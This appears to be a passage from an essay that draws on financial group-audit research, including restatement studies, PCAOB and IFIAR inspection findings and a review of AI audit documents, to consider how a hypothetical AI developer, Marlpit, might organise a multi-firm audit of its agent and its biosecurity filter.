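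The association with restatements came mainly from foreign firms that were in countries where few people speak English well, had a large time difference from the lead firm, had few qualified accountants, or had no experience of the client's industry. Competent firms seemed to overcome the difficulties of location. The researchers later extended the sample to 7,582 company-years and found much the same pattern, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants.

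This is hard to reconcile with Downey and Bedard, who found that language barriers made little difference. Perhaps this is because the two asked leads about trouble, while Burke and colleagues counted errors that were discovered later. A lead who misunderstands a foreign colleague may not notice any trouble at the time.

*Involvement of Component Auditors in Multinational Group Audits* (Carson, Simnett and colleagues, 2014) used Australian disclosures of the fees companies paid to each auditor. Using other firms was associated with better audits as long as the lead firm did a substantial amount of the work itself. Audit quality fell beyond a certain level of outside involvement.

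### Do the other firms cause the problems?

Large companies with complicated foreign operations need more foreign auditors, and their accounts are harder to get right whoever audits them. For this reason alone, foreign auditors could appear to make audits worse even if they actually improve them.

| | Little work by other firms | Much work by other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple companies | 36 of 900 restate (4%) | 3 of 100 restate (3%) |
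| Complex companies | 12 of 100 restate (12%) | 81 of 900 restate (9%) |
| All companies | 48 of 1,000 restate (4.8%) | 84 of 1,000 restate (8.4%) |

More work by other firms is associated with fewer restatements among simple companies and also among complex ones. But when all the companies are combined, it is associated with 75% more restatements, because most companies that need a lot of outside work are complex, and complex companies have more restatements.

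To guard against this, Burke and colleagues controlled for size, foreign subsidiaries and other signs of complexity. They also matched 376 audits in which foreign firms did a high share of the work with 376 similar audits in which they did a low share. The association with restatements remained, but the evidence for it was weaker. If there were no association, chance would produce a result this strong a little less than one time in ten. Matching also can't account for differences that the researchers couldn't measure.

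Comparing subsidiaries instead of whole companies gives the opposite result. *Do Foreign Component Auditors Harm Financial Reporting Quality?* (2021) compares similar foreign subsidiaries of American multinationals, some of which the lead auditor had hired another firm to audit. Financial reporting quality was higher at those subsidiaries than at the rest. The subsidiaries weren't assigned at random either, since lead auditors choose where to use another firm and might choose subsidiaries with good records.

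I think both results could be right. A subsidiary probably gets a better audit if someone local examines it, while a lead that has to combine many other people's work has more chances to miss something. For Marlpit, hiring a biosecurity firm would then improve the work on biology but make the lead's job harder.

### Does a named lead make a difference?

Burke and colleagues studied only audits in which one American firm had accepted responsibility for the whole audit. Restatements still rose with the share of work that foreign firms did, so a responsible lead does not remove the problem. The study can't show whether the audits would have been worse if responsibility had been divided, because it excluded audits of that kind.

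A working paper published by the PCAOB, *Does Information on Audit Participants Explain Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations?*, examines the role of the lead partner. Audits involving foreign auditors were of lower quality on several measures despite taking more hours, so a lack of effort is probably not the explanation. Some tests suggested that quality improved around the time the lead partner changed. But the lead partner's characteristics, such as how important the client was to that partner, made a difference to restatements only when the whole team was American, and restatements stayed high under any lead partner when foreign auditors took part.

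This fits the idea that a lead has less influence over an audit as other people do more of it, but it doesn't show whether requiring a signature changes an audit. To test that, researchers would compare audits from before and after a regulator began to require a named person to sign, ideally alongside similar audits that the rule didn't cover.

### What inspectors find

Audit regulators inspect samples of finished audits and record "findings", which are significant failures to follow auditing standards. IFIAR, the international forum of these regulators, collects the results for the six largest accounting networks. In IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), 35% of 836 audits of listed companies had at least one finding, though inspectors did not look at every topic in every audit.

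| Topic | Audits in which inspectors examined it | Audits with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting estimates | 498 | 112 (22%) |
| Testing of internal controls | 641 | 88 (14%) |
| Use of experts and specialists | 395 | 23 (6%) |
| Review and supervision | 420 | 23 (5%) |
| Group audits | 348 | 18 (5%) |

By this measure, auditors have much more trouble judging uncertain numbers than working with other firms or specialists. This is a concern for AI audits, where nearly every important conclusion involves an uncertain judgement.

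Some regulators described 15 findings about problems in group audits. In 12 of them, the lead auditor had not thought enough about its own involvement in the other auditors' work, which looks a lot like relying on that work without reviewing it. The other three concerned planning or instructions.

The 5% covers only how auditors handled the group audit, and inspections of the other firms' own work have had worse results. Downey and Bedard cite PCAOB inspections from 2013 that found significant deficiencies in more than 40% of the work examined at foreign firms helping American lead auditors. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so neither figure is a rate for all audits.

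How important the job is to the firm doing it also matters. Downey, Boland and Bedard report in *Monitoring Quality of Group Audits* that PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies more often when a large firm was auditing a small component. The researchers suggest that such work may get less attention than the firm's local clients. Marlpit's lead should bear this in mind if a famous security company offers to fit the audit in between bigger contracts.

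Inspection results also depend on the inspectors. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it reviewed in its 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In October, PCAOB staff reported that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms (covered in Bramwell (2026), *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) is more sceptical. It estimates that the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17% if recent trends had continued, and that the odds that chance explains the drop are about 1 in 14,000.

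The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the government has replaced most of its board and cut its budget and staff. This is speculation, as the post admits, because most of the inspection process is secret. The published rate of 8% can't confirm or rule it out, because inspectors would report the same rate if 20% of audits were still deficient and they now recorded only 40% of the deficient ones.

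Even a correct finding of deficiency doesn't mean that the audited accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. The Center represents the audit industry and so has an interest in separating deficient audits from wrong accounts, but the two are different. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, would define audit quality by how free the audited accounts are of material misstatements.

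I would want both measures for Marlpit. An auditor might clear the biology filter without testing it and turn out to be right. If we only counted wrong opinions, we would mistake that lucky guess for good work. Restatements also leave out any error that nobody finds.

### What the research on AI audits covers

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviews 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings and with other systems. Its starting point is the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The paper attributes the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

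Nearly three-quarters of the AI audits in the review are internal, perhaps because developers control access to the data and the models. More than half of the documents don't specify an auditor's role. The documents that describe joint audits generally don't make clear who leads or who is responsible for the result.

The audits also have little in common. The documents describe more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 different qualities, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about six of the 58 check whether the parts of a system are compatible.

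Gaps are most likely where one company builds its product on another company's model. The documents usually contain separate assessments of the model and the product, and the two companies rarely work together to trace a problem from one to the other. In an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, the use of data and models from outside partners limited what the company and its auditors could check.

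This is evidence of confusion about roles, but not of its consequences. The researchers did not judge whether the audits achieved their aims, and 38 of the 58 documents propose or describe an approach without applying an existing one. The searches ended in November 2024, so they did not cover the embedded evaluations of 2026. More than a third of the documents concern healthcare, while fewer than 30% cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems like Marlpit's. Success was measured in the auditing games described earlier, but those teams were looking for a problem planted in a model, which is a much narrower job than auditing a company.

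### Which findings carry over to AI

The finding that knowledgeable, stable teams have less trouble probably applies to AI audits too, because it isn't specific to financial accounts. It may matter even more for AI, because the foreign firms in Downey and Bedard's sample belonged to the same networks as the lead firms and used broadly similar methods, whereas a virologist and a penetration tester may not mean the same thing by "a serious finding".

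Marlpit's lead could hold a two-day rehearsal in which all eight people audit one small claim about an old version of the agent. This would take 16 person-days, or about 1.5% of the audit's 208 person-weeks. The lead would learn which instructions people misread while there was still time to rewrite them.

The results on scripting are harder to apply to AI audits. Accountants know most of their procedures in advance, whereas someone trying to get past Marlpit's filter has to change approach after each failure. The lead could script the handovers, the deadlines and the format for recording findings, and let the evaluators choose their own attacks.

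A lead should also stay closely involved in AI audits, but the accounting research doesn't establish how much of the work it should do. If Marlpit's lead supplied two of the eight people, the specialists would do 75% of the work. That is about four times the average share for foreign firms in Burke and colleagues' sample and above the sample's maximum of 70%, so the same pattern may not hold at that level. It is also unclear whether quality falls at high levels of outside work because other firms are involved or because the lead has lost track of what they are doing.

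Other results depend on things that AI auditing doesn't have yet. Burke and colleagues could measure a firm's competence by its number of qualified accountants because accountancy has recognised licences. They could count restatements because accounting has settled rules, so people can usually agree later that a set of accounts was wrong. If Marlpit's auditors conclude that its agent gives little help with biological weapons, people may never all agree that the auditors were mistaken.

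AI auditors could create something similar by publicly correcting their reports whenever later evidence overturns a conclusion, and recording which firm did the work and what everyone had missed. Developers could do the same for their own reports, as Anthropic did in August when it downgraded its February verdict. With a few hundred such corrections, researchers could begin to study whether audits by several firms go wrong more often than audits by one. They would still have to account for the possibility that the most complicated developers hire the most auditors, which is probably the case.
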